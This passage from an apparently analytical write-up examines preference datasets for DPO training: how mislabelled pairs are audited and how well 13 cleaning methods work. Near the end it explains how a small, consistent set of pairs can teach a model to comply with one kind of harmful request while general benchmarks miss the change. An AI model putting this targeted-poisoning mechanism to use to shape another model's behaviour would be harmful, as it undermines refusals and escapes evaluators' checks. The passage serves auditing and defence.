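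They also asked GPT-4o-mini for the three most prominent differences in each of 200 pairs. With the reward model's labels, 39.9% of the differences were desirable, meaning that the chosen response was better in a relevant way. With Gemma always chosen, the figure was 36.3%. The standard error of this gap is nearly 3 points, so an audit of this size could not reliably detect it. The trained models differed much more. When GPT-4o-mini compared the smaller model's responses before and after training, 34.2% of the differences were desirable with the reward model's labels and 23.3% with Gemma always chosen.

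### Thirteen ways to clean a dataset

If mislabelled pairs mattered greatly, a general-purpose cleaning method should usually help. In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) applied 13 such methods to HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, PKU-SafeRLHF and HelpSteer2. Some used an LLM judge or reward models to find doubtful labels, while others flagged poor prompts or responses that were too easy to predict. Yeh and Li trained Llama 3 8B on each cleaned dataset and scored its answers with a reward model that none of the cleaning methods had used.

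Cleaning raised the average score in only 22 of the 52 combinations. Methods that flipped the doubtful labels raised it in 3 of 20, and methods that removed pairs raised it in 19 of 32.

The results look much more favourable on the other measure. In 45 of the 52 cases, GPT-4o rated the model trained on cleaned data at least as good as the original more than half the time. But this measure counts ties as successes, so two equally good models would also pass 50%. In one case the cleaned model passed with 52.5% even though its average reward fell from 6.3 to 3.3.

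Only one method raised the average reward on all four datasets. It removes a pair if more than half of six reward models score the rejected response higher than the chosen one. Across five base models, it helped every time on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, but in only half of the cases on UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2 combined. The gains may partly reflect that the six models favor the same kinds of responses as the reward model that did the scoring. Cleaning also changed the chosen responses that the base models were trained to imitate before DPO, so the change in preference pairs may not account for all of the gain.

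Yeh and Li read 50 of the HelpSteer2 pairs that the vote marked as unreliable and found many poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request to describe products with no product data supplied. Neither response to such a prompt is likely to be good, so flipping the label doesn't help. Flipping worked better in OLMo 2, where the rejected response usually showed the wanted behaviour.

### Many doubtful pairs, or a few consistent ones

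Many doubtful pairs are close calls, where either label would be reasonable. Their labelling errors partly cancel, so removing these pairs changes the direction of training very little. Some may be useful, since Moya and colleagues found that randomly labelled ties reduce a model's reliance on irrelevant properties. A filter that removes every close call would also remove these ties.

A small group of pairs has more influence if all of its labels agree and no other pairs contradict them. Suppose 100 of a dataset's 10,000 pairs concern one unusual kind of request, and in all 100 the chosen response complies and the rejected one refuses. If the other pairs are balanced, the mean difference in compliance is only 0.01 over the whole dataset but 1 among those 100 pairs. A language model's response depends on the prompt, so the model can learn to comply with requests of that kind without changing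 how it answers others.

A general benchmark would barely show the change. If 1% of its questions tested the affected behavior, even a complete reversal on those questions would move the score by at most one point. The averages that Djuhera and colleagues report mostly cover knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, so they could rise while refusals got worse. Goodfire found that DPO on Dolci and Tülu 3's pairs improved general performance but weakened refusals. A standard test could also miss the change in OLMo 2, because it appeared mainly when harmful requests came with formatting instructions.

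However, a dataset can consistently reward a habit without changing how the trained model behaves. Removing the fan-fiction pairs from Dolci did not reduce the habit they rewarded, perhaps because the model had learned it from earlier training data. Whether a finding matters therefore depends on what the model learns from the rest of its training data about responding to the same kind of prompt. An auditor can check this only by retraining the model and testing it on such prompts.
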